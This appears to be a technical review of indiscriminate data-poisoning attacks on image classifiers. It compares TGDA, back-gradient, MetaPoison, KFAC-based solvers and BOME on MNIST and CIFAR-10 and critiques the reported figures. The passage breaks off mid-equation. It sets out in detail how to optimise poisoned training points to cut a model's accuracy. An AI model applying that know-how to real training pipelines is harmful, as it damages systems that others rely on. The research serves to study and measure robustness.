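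A Newton step moves toward any nearby point where the gradient is zero, even if that point is a minimum for a player who is maximising. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with (x² + 1)(2 + sin y), where one player minimises over x and the other maximises over y. Started near the minimum at y = −π/2, the Newton methods stay there, while the gradient methods leave and reach the maximum at y = π/2. In poisoning, the equivalent failure would be a model that settles at a saddle point of its training loss, which ordinary training would leave. Zhang and colleagues advise starting with a gradient method and switching to Newton steps near a solution.

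In a poisoning attack, both alternatives also need a second linear solve per round, because the solves involving the validation gradient and the model's correction have different right-hand sides. Lu and colleagues chose TGDA because it appeared most effective in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures for those experiments.

### One generator for all the poisoned points

The MNIST generator is a network with three fully connected layers. The CIFAR-10 generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, with three convolutional layers and three transposed convolutional layers. Each generator takes an image and its label and outputs a poisoned image with the same label. The inputs are the first εN images of the training set. These images also remain in the clean data, so each poisoned image begins as a near-copy of an example the model already trains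 on.

Optimising θ instead of pixels keeps the number of outer variables fixed as the number of poisoned images grows. The poisoned MNIST images contain 987,840 pixels at ε = 3% and 32.9 million at ε = 100%, but the generator has the same number of parameters in both cases. Every image depends on the same θ, so one update changes them all. However, the attack can find only sets of images that the generator can produce. Lu and colleagues suggest that their generator may not be expressive enough to produce very strong attacks on neural networks.

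To compute the final score, they train one model on the clean data and another from scratch on the clean and poisoned data, using the same settings (100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1), and report the difference in test accuracy. The score does not use the weights that the loop reached. They stress that the two training runs must match, because a model trained for fewer steps would underfit and make the attack look stronger.

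Lu and colleagues also state that running time does not grow with ε. This is nearly true, but it depends on how the program forms its batches. In one round on the full data, the work divides as follows:

| Part of the round | Images processed | At ε = 3% | At ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation gradient | validation set | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Each Hessian-vector product | clean and poisoned | 43,260 | 84,000 |
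| Mixed derivative and generator | poisoned | 1,260 | 42,000 |
| Each descent step | clean and poisoned | 43,260 | 84,000 |

The number of linear solves stays the same, but the Hessian-vector products and descent steps take nearly twice as long at ε = 100%. With fixed-size batches, each update takes the same time, but one pass through the data needs more updates. The paper reports attacks with ε up to 100% but not how long each one took.

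A factor of about two is still small compared with the factor for methods that optimise one point after another. Their running time is proportional to the number of points, so going from 3% to 100% would multiply it by at least 33.

### How many steps each side takes

Lu and colleagues tested the step counts on MNIST with logistic regression and a three-layer network. The table shows the drop in test accuracy in percentage points. They report that m = 20, n = 1 takes ten times as much computation as the default. The other times are estimates based on that ratio and assume the same number of rounds.

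| m (attacker) | n (model) | Logistic regression | Network | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 | 10.5 |

The test set has 10,000 images, so the drop of 0.02 is two images and the drop of 1.71 is 171.

With n = 0, the weights stay at the values learned from clean data, and the attack has almost no effect. In the averaging model, the total gradient is zero at the clean weight. A real classifier's validation gradient isn't exactly zero after clean training, but it is small and never reflects the damage the poisoned points do. A single descent step per round recovers most of the default setting's effect on logistic regression and two thirds of its effect on the network.

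The best result comes from 20 attacker steps and one model step. Lu and colleagues conclude that more total gradient steps solve the outer problem better. That doesn't explain why 20 of each does worse than the default, since it takes just as many attacker steps. Step size is another possible explanation. While w is fixed, successive total gradients may point in similar directions. In the averaging model they are identical, so 20 steps of 0.01 have the same effect as one step of 0.2. Running m = 1 with a larger α would test this with about a tenth of the computation.

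The reported ratio also gives a rough estimate of how long a total gradient takes. If one total gradient step takes as long as t descent steps, the default round takes t + 20 and the m = 20 round takes 20t + 1. A ratio of ten gives t ≈ 20. If a Hessian-vector product takes three to five times as long as a gradient, and the solves and descent steps use batches of the same size, each solve has time for about four to six CG iterations. Such a short solve would miss much of the response in flat directions.

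### Pretraining, move order and the shared loss

The other ablations change one part of the default attack at a time. The table again shows the drop in MNIST test accuracy and adds results for a convolutional neural network (CNN) with two convolutional layers.

| Version | Logistic regression | Network | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Generator not pretrained | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
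| Cold start | 2.51 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Defender moves first | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Shared loss (zero-sum) | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |

The paper prints the cold-start drop for logistic regression as 2.41, but its accuracies of 92.35% and 89.84% differ by 2.51.

Pretraining the generator to reconstruct clean images makes a large difference for every model. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that poisoned images need to resemble clean ones. However, pretraining also changes where the optimisation starts. A generator with random parameters starts from images that look nothing like digits, and gradient steps from there may never reach a good solution. The images optimised against logistic regression also count against resemblance as the main cause, because they do the most damage despite being visibly different from clean digits.

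Lu and colleagues also conclude that a model is more robust if its defender moves first, but this result is harder to interpret. When the defender leads, the attacker should respond to fixed weights, but its ordinary gradient is then zero, as in simple gradient descent-ascent. They call the reversed game analogous but give no equations for it, so it is unclear which updates they ran. If they scored the reversed game in the usual way, by retraining from scratch, the smaller drops show that it produced weaker poisoned points, not a stronger model.

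The attack fails on all three models when the two players share the loss f, which rewards images merely for being hard to fit. The accuracies for the network and the CNN are identical to those in the paper's main comparison for Min-max, an older zero-sum attack, so the two sets of figures may not be independent.

The shared loss works better when an attacker can alter existing training data. Lu and colleagues used it to alter CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-18, which reaches 94.95% accuracy on clean data. Altering every training image cut accuracy to 16.65%, but altering 80% of them cut it only to 85.77%. The remaining clean images were enough for the model to learn most of the task, and an attacker who can only add points leaves all the clean data in place.

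### Warm and cold starts

In the default loop, each round starts from the previous round's weights, which is called a warm start. A cold start resets the model to the same initial weights each round. Warm starts save time because the weights are already close to a minimum when x has changed only a little. But the weights can also keep effects of earlier poisoned points that the current points would not produce.

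A linear model with two weights shows this. It predicts a · w and trains on one example with features a and label 1, starting from w = (0, 0). With a = (1, 0), training gives w = (1, 0). The attacker then changes the features to (0, 1). Training from a warm start changes only the second weight and ends at (1, 1), because the new example does not constrain the first. Retraining from scratch gives (0, 1). If the validation loss is half the squared length of w, the loop reports a loss of 1, but the retrained model's loss is 0.5.

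Vicol and colleagues find in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that weights obtained from warm starts can encode a surprising amount of information about the outer objective, even when there are few outer variables. In a poisoning attack, the loop's model could therefore look badly damaged even though the final poisoned points do little harm by themselves.

Lu and colleagues found that their cold-start attack did less damage than the default on all three models. They infer that warm starts suit indiscriminate poisoning and that their outer problem is not highly overparameterised. Their cold-start formula is unusual, though:

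$$
w \leftarrow w_{\text{pre}} - \beta\, \nabla_w f(\theta, w) .
$$

Here w_pre is the vector of weights trained on clean data. The formula subtracts every gradient from w_pre, not from the latest weights, so the model never moves more than one step from w_pre. In a direction with curvature 0.1 and β = 0.1, repeating this update gives about 1% of the response of a fully trained model, compared with 18% for 20 ordinary descent steps. If the program follows the formula literally, the experiment compares a warm start with a model that hardly responds to the poisoned points, and a standard cold start could do better.

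Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, give a theoretical reason why warm starts often help. They prove that a method without warm starts can need close to the fewest possible gradient samples as the required accuracy increases. But the constants in their bound depend on the greatest distance, over all x, between the initial weights and the solution, whereas with a warm start only the distance in the first round matters.

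Another experiment compared several methods for poisoning MNIST. The attacker added noise to 9,000 of the 45,000 training images, with a limit on the total size of the noise in each image. The target was a logistic regression model with a penalty on its weights. All methods had the same budget of two million single-example gradients and Hessian-vector products, and each was run with 200 random configurations. The final score was the accuracy of a linear model trained for 1,000 steps on the poisoned data, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

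| Method | Warm start for | Best test accuracy | Mean of ten best |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochBiO | weights | 76.78% | 79.97% |
| Amigo | weights and linear solve | 78.01% | 79.29% |
| BSGM | neither | 78.05% | 80.90% |
| ALSET | weights | 90.89% | 90.99% |

Warm starts gave StochBiO and Amigo a small advantage over BSGM, the method Grazzi and colleagues propose, but the means differ by no more than about the spread among each method's ten best configurations. The number of training steps per round mattered far more. ALSET takes one, while the best configurations of the other three took between 155 and 418. Noise also contributed. A related single-step method reached 90.75% with batches of 90 images and 83.03% with the full training set. Lu and colleagues used batches of 1,000 for the single descent step that worked fairly well for them.

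This experiment changes existing images and affects a fifth of the training set, so its accuracies are not comparable with attacks that add 3%. The penalty also gives the model a single minimum, so warm and cold starts eventually reach the same weights and differ only in speed. The experiment therefore can't show the kind of memory that appears in the two-weight example.

### Checks on a reported result

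A reviewer can reasonably ask for four checks that help distinguish a faulty attack from a robust model, and a strong attack from a lucky training run.

**Finite differences.** A small convex model, such as logistic regression with a penalty and a few hundred training examples, allows a direct test of the total gradient. The tester chooses a direction d in the space of poisoned pixels, moves the points by h in that direction and by h in the opposite one, and retrains to convergence each time. The slope

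$$
\frac{\ell(x + hd) - \ell(x - hd)}{2h}
$$

should match the dot product of d and D_xℓ. In the averaging model with x = 5 and h = 0.1, the two losses are 0.13005 and 0.12005, which gives the correct slope of 0.05.

One of the directions should be the total gradient itself, since a random direction among thousands of pixels is nearly perpendicular to it and gives a slope close to zero. Training must also be precise, because an error of 10⁻⁶ in each loss can change the slope by 10⁻³ when h is 10⁻³. The test finds wrong signs, missing factors of 1/n and solves that stop too early. A pass shows that the code is correct for a convex model, but the gradient can still be inaccurate for a network that has not converged.

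Training the same network twice on the same data can change its accuracy by a few tenths of a point, as much as some of the differences between ablations. The tester should therefore keep the poisoned points fixed, train clean and poisoned models with the same several seeds, and report the mean and spread of the differences. Repeating the attack with new seeds measures a separate source of variation. Lu and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 points for the three models over three runs of the default attack, but none for their ablations. The differences of 0.2 to 0.3 points between the default and m = 20, n = 1 are therefore large compared with the variation between runs only if the other settings vary as little as the default does.

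Adding εN images with random wrong labels, as many as the attack adds, shows how much damage the attacker could do without optimisation. Lu and colleagues instead replace each label y with 10 − y. As printed, this rule leaves the label 5 unchanged and gives the digit 0 a label that doesn't exist, so random wrong labels would make a cleaner baseline. TGDA keeps correct labels, so a second useful baseline is the pretrained generator's output before the attack begins. The difference in damage between that baseline and the final result comes from the total gradient steps.

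The tester should record the accuracy of the loop's final model and of models retrained from scratch on the same poisoned points, using the same test images. If the loop's model is badly damaged and the retrained ones are not, the attack depended on the loop's training history or on one particular minimum. If neither loses much accuracy, the more likely cause is the gradient, the step sizes or the model's real robustness. Lu and colleagues report only the accuracy after retraining. This is the right measure of the attack's strength, but without the accuracy of the loop's model, a reader can't tell how much damage was lost in retraining.

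This comparison should use test accuracy, not validation accuracy. In the experiment by Grazzi and colleagues, the strongest attack reduced validation accuracy to 73.57% but test accuracy only to 76.78%. The gap was 0.4 points for the weakest attack, so most of the 3.21-point gap for the strongest probably comes from optimising the noise and choosing the configuration on the validation images.

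## Measured cost and damage

Lu and colleagues compared TGDA with four earlier attacks on MNIST and with MetaPoison on CIFAR-10, all at ε = 3%. Each table cell gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points, followed by the hours the attack took. Label flips need no optimisation, so no time is listed for them. A dash marks an unreported combination.

| Data and model (clean accuracy) | Label flips | Min-max | Improved min-max | Back-gradient | MetaPoison | TGDA |
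|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression (92.35%) | 1.52 | 2.55, 0.7 h | 2.79, 19 h | 2.53, 27 h | – | 2.79, 1.1 h |
| MNIST, three-layer network (98.04%) | 0.05 | −0.03, 13 h | 0.22, 73 h | 0.37, 239 h | – | 1.50, 15 h |
| MNIST, CNN (99.13%) | 0.01 | −0.42, 63 h | 0.08, 246 h | 0.11, 2,153 h | – | 1.11, 75 h |
| CIFAR-10, CNN (69.44%) | 0.45 | – | – | – | 1.30, 35 h | 4.29, 42 h |
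| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (94.95%) | 0.16 | – | – | – | 2.05, 108 h | 5.54, 162 h |

Improved min-max is a variant of the zero-sum attack. It looks for points that the current model fits badly but a deliberately bad model, chosen in advance, fits well.

The drops in the table are differences between the accuracies printed in the paper. Three of them don't match the drops the paper prints, but the corrections don't change the ranking. For MetaPoison on the CIFAR-10 CNN, the paper prints a drop of 1.13, but its accuracies of 69.44% and 68.14% differ by 1.30. On the MNIST CNN, it prints 0.09 for back-gradient and 0.06 for improved min-max. Both would be right if the clean accuracy were 99.11%, so they may come from a different clean run.

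On logistic regression, the four optimised attacks are within 0.26 points of each other, and label flips do more than half as much damage without any optimisation. TGDA stands out only on neural networks, with four times the damage of back-gradient on the three-layer network and ten times on the CNN. Back-gradient does only 0.11 points of damage on the CNN, however, so TGDA still affects only about one test image in a hundred there.

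The CNN loses the fewest percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the three models. But its error rate more than doubles, from 0.87% to 1.98%, while logistic regression's rises by about a third, from 7.65% to 10.44%. The more accurate model also has the larger relative increase in errors on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 makes twice as many after the attack and the CNN makes 14% more.

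Back-gradient took 16 to 29 times as long as TGDA. Improved min-max took 17 times as long on logistic regression but only three to five times as long on the networks. Plain min-max and MetaPoison were faster than TGDA. The paper's introduction describes TGDA as at least an order of magnitude faster than earlier attacks, but that is true only of back-gradient and of improved min-max on logistic regression. The experiments ran on a cluster with two kinds of graphics card, so small differences in time may come from the hardware.

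### Two causes of the speed-up over back-gradient

Lu and colleagues ran the published back-gradient code, which optimises one poisoned point at a time. Its 2,153 hours on the CNN works out to 1.7 hours for each of the 1,260 points. TGDA's generator produces all the points together, so the comparison changes both how the attack computes its gradient and how many points it optimises in each step.

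Unrolling can handle many points at once, because a single backward pass through the training steps gives the derivative for every poisoned pixel. The program could then pass that derivative on to a generator, as TGDA does. The MNIST comparison does not include an unrolled attack with the same generator, which would separate the two causes.

In *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, Mehra and Hamm (2019) timed gradient computation by unrolling and by an iterative linear solve on four small synthetic problems. Both methods used the same number of inner steps per outer update. With ten inner steps, 10,000 outer updates took 95 to 138 seconds with unrolling and 61 to 81 seconds with the linear solve. Unrolling took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on each problem. With one inner step, the two methods were about equally fast on the problems where both times are clear.

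These problems have only ten dimensions, so fixed software overheads probably account for much of the time, and the ratio could differ for a neural network. But a factor below two is much smaller than 16 to 29, so most of the time TGDA saves over back-gradient probably comes from generating the poisoned points together.

Generating poisoned points one at a time is slow when each point requires a separate total gradient calculation. Min-max also works sequentially, but it does not compute how the trained weights respond to each point, and it finished before TGDA on all three models.

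The difference in damage has the same two possible causes, since points optimised together can complement each other. Training-set size also matters, and the 2017 back-gradient experiments used at most 1,000 training images. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set for the task of telling 1s from 7s, with ε fixed at 3%, both back-gradient and the 2012 attack on support vector machines became less effective.

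A result on a small sample can overstate the damage to a model trained on the full dataset. It also doesn't show how long the attack would take on the full dataset, because poisoning 3% of 1,000 images means optimizing only 30 points.

### MetaPoison and the eight GPUs

The comparison with MetaPoison is more tightly controlled. Lu and colleagues ran MetaPoison with its published settings inside their own procedure of pretraining, attacking and retraining. TGDA did about three times as much damage on both CIFAR-10 models.

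Part of that gap comes from using MetaPoison, which was designed for targeted attacks, to lower overall accuracy. It also had only 60 outer updates, whereas TGDA ran for 200 epochs with at least one update in each. A fairer test would run both attacks with the same amount of computation and tune both to lower overall accuracy.

The running times are hard to compare because TGDA used eight GPUs on CIFAR-10 and the paper does not give the number for MetaPoison. If the times are elapsed hours, TGDA used 336 GPU-hours on the CNN and 1,296 on ResNet-18. MetaPoison used about a tenth as much computation if it ran on a single GPU, but if it also ran on eight, TGDA used only 1.2 to 1.5 times as much. Lu and colleagues call MetaPoison the more efficient attack, since two unrolled steps are much quicker to compute than a total gradient.

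Running TGDA directly on a model as large as ResNet-18 took too much computation, so Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and ran a separate attack on each, using eight GPUs. If the split was equal, each attack had 4,375 clean training images and about 131 poisoned ones. If each attack trained its own model, it optimised its poisoned images against a model trained on an eighth of the data. The drop of 5.54 points is still a valid measurement, because the final test retrains on all the data. But it measures the combined effect of eight small attacks, and a single attack on the full problem might do better or worse.

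### A better solver roughly doubles the damage

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) repeated the poisoning experiments. It compared TGDA using its original conjugate gradient solver with TGDA using KFAC, which directly inverts a layer-by-layer approximation of the curvature. It also tested BOME, a method for nested problems that uses only first derivatives. The table gives the drop in accuracy at ε = 3%, in percentage points averaged over five runs, and the time taken in hours.

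| Data and model (clean accuracy) | TGDA with CG | KFAC | BOME | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression (92.34%) | 2.78, 0.7 h | 5.40, 0.4 h | 2.22, 0.4 h | 1.52 |
| MNIST, small network (98.02%) | 1.48, 7.3 h | 3.99, 3.2 h | 1.63, 3.0 h | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN (64.30%) | 2.04, 21.5 h | 3.44, 6.2 h | 2.15, 5.9 h | 0.17 |

KFAC did 1.7 to 2.7 times as much damage as CG in 29% to 57% of the time CG took. The spread over the five runs was at most 0.07 points, which is too small to explain these gains.

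If everything else in the loop took as long as before, the linear solve accounted for at least 43% of TGDA's running time on logistic regression, 56% on the small network and 71% on the CNN. The true shares are higher because KFAC also takes time. These shares roughly agree with the 2022 step-count experiment, which implied that one total gradient takes about as long as the 20 descent steps that follow it.

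### What this means for earlier estimates of robustness

The small MNIST network was no more fragile in 2026 than in 2022. Its clean accuracy, the number of poisoned points and the result of the CG version of the attack were all nearly the same. The network's worst-case drop is at least 2.7 times the 1.50 points measured earlier.

The pattern is the same for logistic regression on MNIST, but the differences are smaller. The default attack of Lu and colleagues lowers accuracy by 2.79 points, and taking 20 attacker steps per round raises the loss to 3.06 points. Poisoned points optimised against the CNN lower the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than points optimised against logistic regression itself. With KFAC, the loss is 5.40 points. All four figures are for the same kind of model at the same ε, and each is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

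The choice of solver also affects comparisons between models. With CG, logistic regression lost 1.9 times as many points as the small network, which looked like evidence that networks resist poisoning. With KFAC the ratio is 1.35, and the network loses more points than logistic regression did in 2022, so some of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the earlier attack. Liao and colleagues still conclude from the smaller drops on the networks that they are less vulnerable, but a better solver could narrow the gap again. Their CNN was also tested on a different dataset, so its drop is weak evidence of whether the architecture itself is more robust.

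The CIFAR-10 result needs a separate caution. TGDA lowered the CNN's accuracy by 4.29 points in 2022 but by only 2.04 in the 2026 rerun, so KFAC's 3.44 is an improvement on the rerun and not on the older figure. Several things differ between the two experiments:

- The clean model was five points less accurate in 2026, at 64.30% instead of 69.44%.
- The 2026 step sizes were the other way round, at 0.1 for the attacker and 0.01 for the model.
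- Lu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 attack over eight GPUs.
- The 2026 appendix describes a generator that starts from random noise, whereas the 2022 generator starts from training images.

Any of these could matter, and the drop for the same named attack on the same dataset changed by more than the difference between solvers. A team that reports a robustness figure should rerun the baseline in its own setup, as Liao and colleagues did, and also quote the strongest published result.

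Even the larger drops are small compared with those that changing the weights directly can cause. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) compares TGDA with GradPC, which uses gradients to overwrite the trained weights. With a perturbation of size 1, GradPC lowered MNIST accuracy by 70.87 points for logistic regression, 66.90 for the network and 86.15 for the CNN. In the same model order, the paper lists TGDA perturbations of size 2.45, 0.55 and 0.74 on the same scale, with accuracy drops of only 2.79, 1.50 and 1.11 points.

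For logistic regression, the poisoned points moved the weights more than GradPC did, but in a much less harmful direction. Some of that movement may have been along flat directions that hardly affect predictions. An attacker who only adds data is limited to weights that training produces, so the comparison doesn't show that poisoning could do as much damage as GradPC.

### What the KFAC result does not isolate

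Switching from CG to KFAC changes the curvature matrix as well as the accuracy of the solve. KFAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian, omits interactions between layers, damps each factor separately and, in these experiments, estimates curvature from the true labels. A fair test would change these one at a time.

The logistic regression results rule out some of the explanations. The model's outputs are linear in its weights, so the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out is zero. It has only one layer, so there are no interactions between layers to ignore, and its loss is convex. The drop still rose from 2.78 to 5.40. For this model, the gain must come from CG stopping too early, the damping, KFAC's averaging or use of true labels, or the size of the attacker's steps.

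Step size may be part of the explanation, because a more complete solve usually returns a longer vector. In the two-weight example, an exact solver would move the poisoned points 25 times as far as a single CG iteration with the same learning rate. Two results suggest that step size isn't the whole explanation. In the 2022 experiment, taking 20 attacker steps per round added only 0.27 points on logistic regression. In the 2026 experiment, the CG baseline hardly changed when the attacker's learning rate was ten times higher. But both experiments also changed how the model trained, so neither isolates the effect of step size.

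Using the exact inverse Hessian would settle much of this. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 weights including biases, so its full Hessian takes up about 250 MB, and an ordinary computer can factorise it. If TGDA with the exact inverse and light damping did as much damage as it does with KFAC, the older attack was probably weaker because it left the solve unfinished. If it did no more damage than with CG, KFAC's approximations would be increasing the damage for some reason other than accuracy.

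In data hypercleaning, Liao and colleagues tried CG and Neumann series on both the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix. On ResNet-18, the Gauss-Newton matrix was slightly more efficient, but KFAC still gave a better balance of accuracy and time than CG or Neumann series with either matrix. This suggests that the choice of matrix is not the main reason for KFAC's advantage in this task. The poisoning experiments don't include a similar comparison, and they use a damping value of 0.001 throughout.

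### Methods that avoid the linear solve

BOME did slightly more damage than TGDA with CG on both networks, by 0.15 points on MNIST and 0.11 on CIFAR-10, and took less than half the time. BOME never computes a second derivative, so in these runs the curvature information from CG gave TGDA no advantage over a first-order method on the networks. On logistic regression, where the linear system is easier to solve, TGDA did 0.56 points more damage than BOME.

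BOME belongs to a family called value-function methods. These treat the weights w as a second variable that the attacker may choose, subject to the condition that the training loss at w is as low as training could make it:

$$
f(x, w) - f(x, w^*(x)) \le 0 .
$$

The left side is never negative, so the condition holds only if w is a minimiser. The gradient of the left side with respect to x is ∇_x f(x, w) − ∇_x f(x, w*), which needs only first derivatives. Moving w* has no first-order effect on the second term because w* is at a minimum.

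The model that averages ten training values shows how this moves a poisoned point. At x = 5, the trained weight is 0.5. If the attacker raises w to 0.6 to increase the validation loss, the gap in the condition, 5(w − x/10)², becomes 0.05, and its slope with respect to x is −0.1. Increasing x therefore reduces the gap, which reaches zero at x = 6 because training on that value gives a weight of 0.6.

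BOME estimates w* with a limited number of training steps. If those steps make little progress in a flat direction, the estimated gap is too small and the poisoned points get too weak a signal. Poor conditioning therefore affects BOME too, even though it does not solve a linear system.

Mehra and Hamm avoid the solve in another way. Their method penalises the squared length of the training gradient. For a poisoning attack, it minimises

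$$
-\ell(w) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\, \big\| \nabla_w f(x, w) \big\|^2
$$

over both w and x, increasing γ as it goes. When w minimises this function for a fixed x, its gradient with respect to w is zero, which gives

$$
\gamma\, (\nabla_{ww} f)\, \nabla_w f = \nabla_w \ell .
$$

γ∇_w f solves the same linear system as v in TGDA, so multiplying the small training gradient that remains at w by γ gives the vector that CG would have to compute. The derivative of the penalty with respect to x then equals ∇_xw f · v, and a descent step on x moves the poisoned points along the total gradient. In the averaging model with w = 0.5, γ∇_w f is 0.05, as expected.

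The penalty method still needs a Hessian-vector product at every inner step. It replaces the separate linear solve with a harder minimisation over w, so poor conditioning can slow it as well. In the synthetic tests with ten inner steps, it took 53 to 63 seconds, slightly less than the linear solve. Mehra and Hamm also attacked a model's overall accuracy on MNIST with 60 poisoned points. They report that the penalty method outperformed unrolling and did about as well as solving the linear system.

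### Altering every training image

Nested methods do less well when the attacker can alter the whole training set, as in work on unlearnable examples. Liao and colleagues trained a generator against a CNN to alter all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 25 out of 255. They then trained a CNN and a ResNet-18 on the altered images and measured accuracy on clean images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

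| Method | Nested | ResNet-18 | CNN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | – | 92.36% | 86.89% | – |
| Error-minimising noise | no | 32.71% | 21.83% | under 0.5 h |
| Implicit differentiation with KFAC | yes | 42.33% | 22.96% | 3.8 h |
| BOME | yes | 48.09% | 26.34% | 2.2 h |
| Implicit differentiation with CG | yes | 78.23% | 57.32% | 11.5 h |
| StocBiO (Neumann series) | yes | 84.92% | 75.13% | 6.7 h |

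Error-minimising noise beat every nested method on both models and took the least time. This attack adds noise that makes the training images easier to fit. The model learns to predict labels from the noise and learns less about the images themselves, so it fails on clean images. The noise and the weights are both updated to reduce the same training loss, so ordinary gradient descent can update both without computing how the trained weights respond to the noise.

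Among the nested methods, KFAC again did far better than CG. The chosen limit probably helped all of them, since Liao and colleagues found that most nested algorithms had little effect below 25/255. Tuning was also uneven, as Liao and colleagues ran BOME with batches of 256 images after it failed with 512. The appendix gives the classifier's learning rate as 0, which is presumably a misprint because the classifier could not train at that rate. Anyone repeating the experiment therefore lacks the true value.

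The simple method loses its advantage when the attacker can only add data. Lu and colleagues generated error-minimising noise for CIFAR-10 images and added 3% altered images to the clean data. Accuracy fell by 0.44 percentage points on the CNN and 0.19 on ResNet-18, about the same as with label flips. TGDA reduced it by 4.29 and 5.54 points. Because the clean images are still in the training set, the model can't rely on the noise.

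### Frozen feature extractors

Many developers now train only a linear layer for each task, on top of a pre-trained feature extractor whose weights stay fixed. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the TGDA code to this case. The attacker adds images to the labelled data used to train the linear layer but cannot change the extractor.

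The experiments used two extractors, both trained without labels. One is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which gives 89.71% clean accuracy on that dataset. The other is a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, which gives 93.03% on CIFAR-10. Each attack had an unconstrained and a constrained version. The constrained version keeps pixel values within the range of clean images and penalises the squared distance between each poisoned image and its clean original. The table shows the drop in accuracy caused by TGDA, in percentage points.

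| ε (poisoned images) | CIFAR-10 extractor, unconstrained | CIFAR-10 extractor, constrained | ImageNet extractor, unconstrained | ImageNet extractor, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (1,500) | 4.28 | 2.19 | 5.19 | 3.32 |
| 10% (5,000) | 5.45 | 2.26 | 6.06 | 3.59 |
| 50% (25,000) | 13.16 | 6.04 | 14.29 | 7.78 |
| 100% (50,000) | 19.33 | 11.05 | 20.10 | 13.06 |

The constraints remove between 35% and 59% of the damage. The unconstrained figures are useful for judging the optimiser, but the constrained columns are the better guide to the threat because unconstrained attacks allow pixel values that no ordinary image file could hold. The table does not show how much of the reduction comes from limiting pixel values and how much from the penalty on distance.

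Raising the number of poisoned images from 1,500 to 5,000 adds only 0.07 points of damage in the constrained attack on the CIFAR-10 extractor. The evaluation uses the same random seed for every attack, so a difference this small could easily be noise. Raising the poisoned share from 3% to 100% takes 33 times as many images and does about five times the damage.

The damage is greater with the ImageNet extractor in every row. Lu, Yang and colleagues suggest that the change of dataset makes the final layer easier to poison. But the two extractors also differ in architecture, training method and number of features (2,048 against 512), and any of these could be responsible. Changing only the pretraining data would test their explanation.

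Freezing the extractor makes the total gradient more reliable because the cross-entropy loss of a linear layer is convex. There are no saddles to reverse the gradient's sign, and retraining cannot end at a local minimum with a different loss. The linear system is also small. With 512 features and ten classes, the layer has 5,130 weights and biases, and its Hessian takes up about 105 MB. The Hessian is still singular, because adding the same numbers to the weights and biases of all ten classes leaves every prediction unchanged. These changes don't affect the validation loss either, so the validation gradient has no component in those 513 directions, and light damping handles them safely.

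Even so, TGDA falls far short of the worst case here. At ε = 3% without constraints, gradient canceling, which steers training towards bad weights chosen in advance, lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 extractor by 29.54 points, against 4.28 for TGDA. The images made by gradient canceling had values about 100 times larger than clean ones. TGDA starts from real images and changes them gradually, so it may never have reached values that large. With constraints, the two attacks were close, at 2.50 and 2.19 points. A convex inner problem makes the gradient more reliable, but the extractor's mapping from pixels to features is still highly nonlinear, so gradient ascent on the images can stop at a poor local maximum.

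Error-minimising noise, the strongest attack on ordinary networks, is much weaker against a frozen extractor. Training a ResNet-18 from random weights on fully altered data lowers its accuracy by 74.84 points. The drop is 26.43 points when all the weights are trained from a pretrained start, and 7.55 points when only the final layer is trained. The constrained TGDA attack at ε = 100% lowers the same frozen model's accuracy by 11.05 points, even though all the clean images remain in the training set. The two attacks have different limits on how much an image may change, so these figures don't strictly rank them.

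## Limits on any attack, and the effect of defences

A small accuracy drop can mean that an attack optimised its poisoned points badly, or that no points could have done much more harm. The gains from a better linear solver show that weak optimisation is part of the explanation, but they don't show how much more harm is possible. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2023 paper by the three researchers who applied TGDA to neural networks, starts with a damaged set of weights and examines whether any poisoned points could make training produce them.

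### Which weights training can reach

Let g(μ) be the average gradient of the clean examples at the target weights w, and g(ν) the average gradient of the poisoned points there. Training can settle at w only if the two cancel:

$$
g(\mu) + \varepsilon\, g(\nu) = 0 .
$$

If some allowed set of poisoned points satisfies this equation, the paper calls w "poisoning reachable". For a convex loss, a zero gradient guarantees a minimum, so the condition is also sufficient. For a neural network, w could be a saddle point, or training could converge to a different minimum.

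The loss determines how hard cancellation is. In the model that averages ten training values, each value pulls on the weight in proportion to its distance from the weight. At a target w, the nine clean values pull back with a total force of 9w and the poisoned value x pulls forward with a force of x − w, so the two cancel when x = 10w. With 999 clean values, x would have to be 1,000w, but the attacker could still reach any target.

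Least-squares regression has no threshold either. If features and labels can take any value, any ε above zero is enough to produce any target weights. The 2023 paper checked this on synthetic two-dimensional data, where its attack produced the target model at every ε tested. When there were fewer poisoned points, they lay further from the clean data.

### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression is different because a point that the model already classifies confidently hardly pulls on the weights. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, let z be an example's features multiplied by its label. The margin t = w · z is positive when the model is right. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and its gradient is −z/(1 + eᵗ). Taking the dot product of the cancellation condition with w gives

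$$
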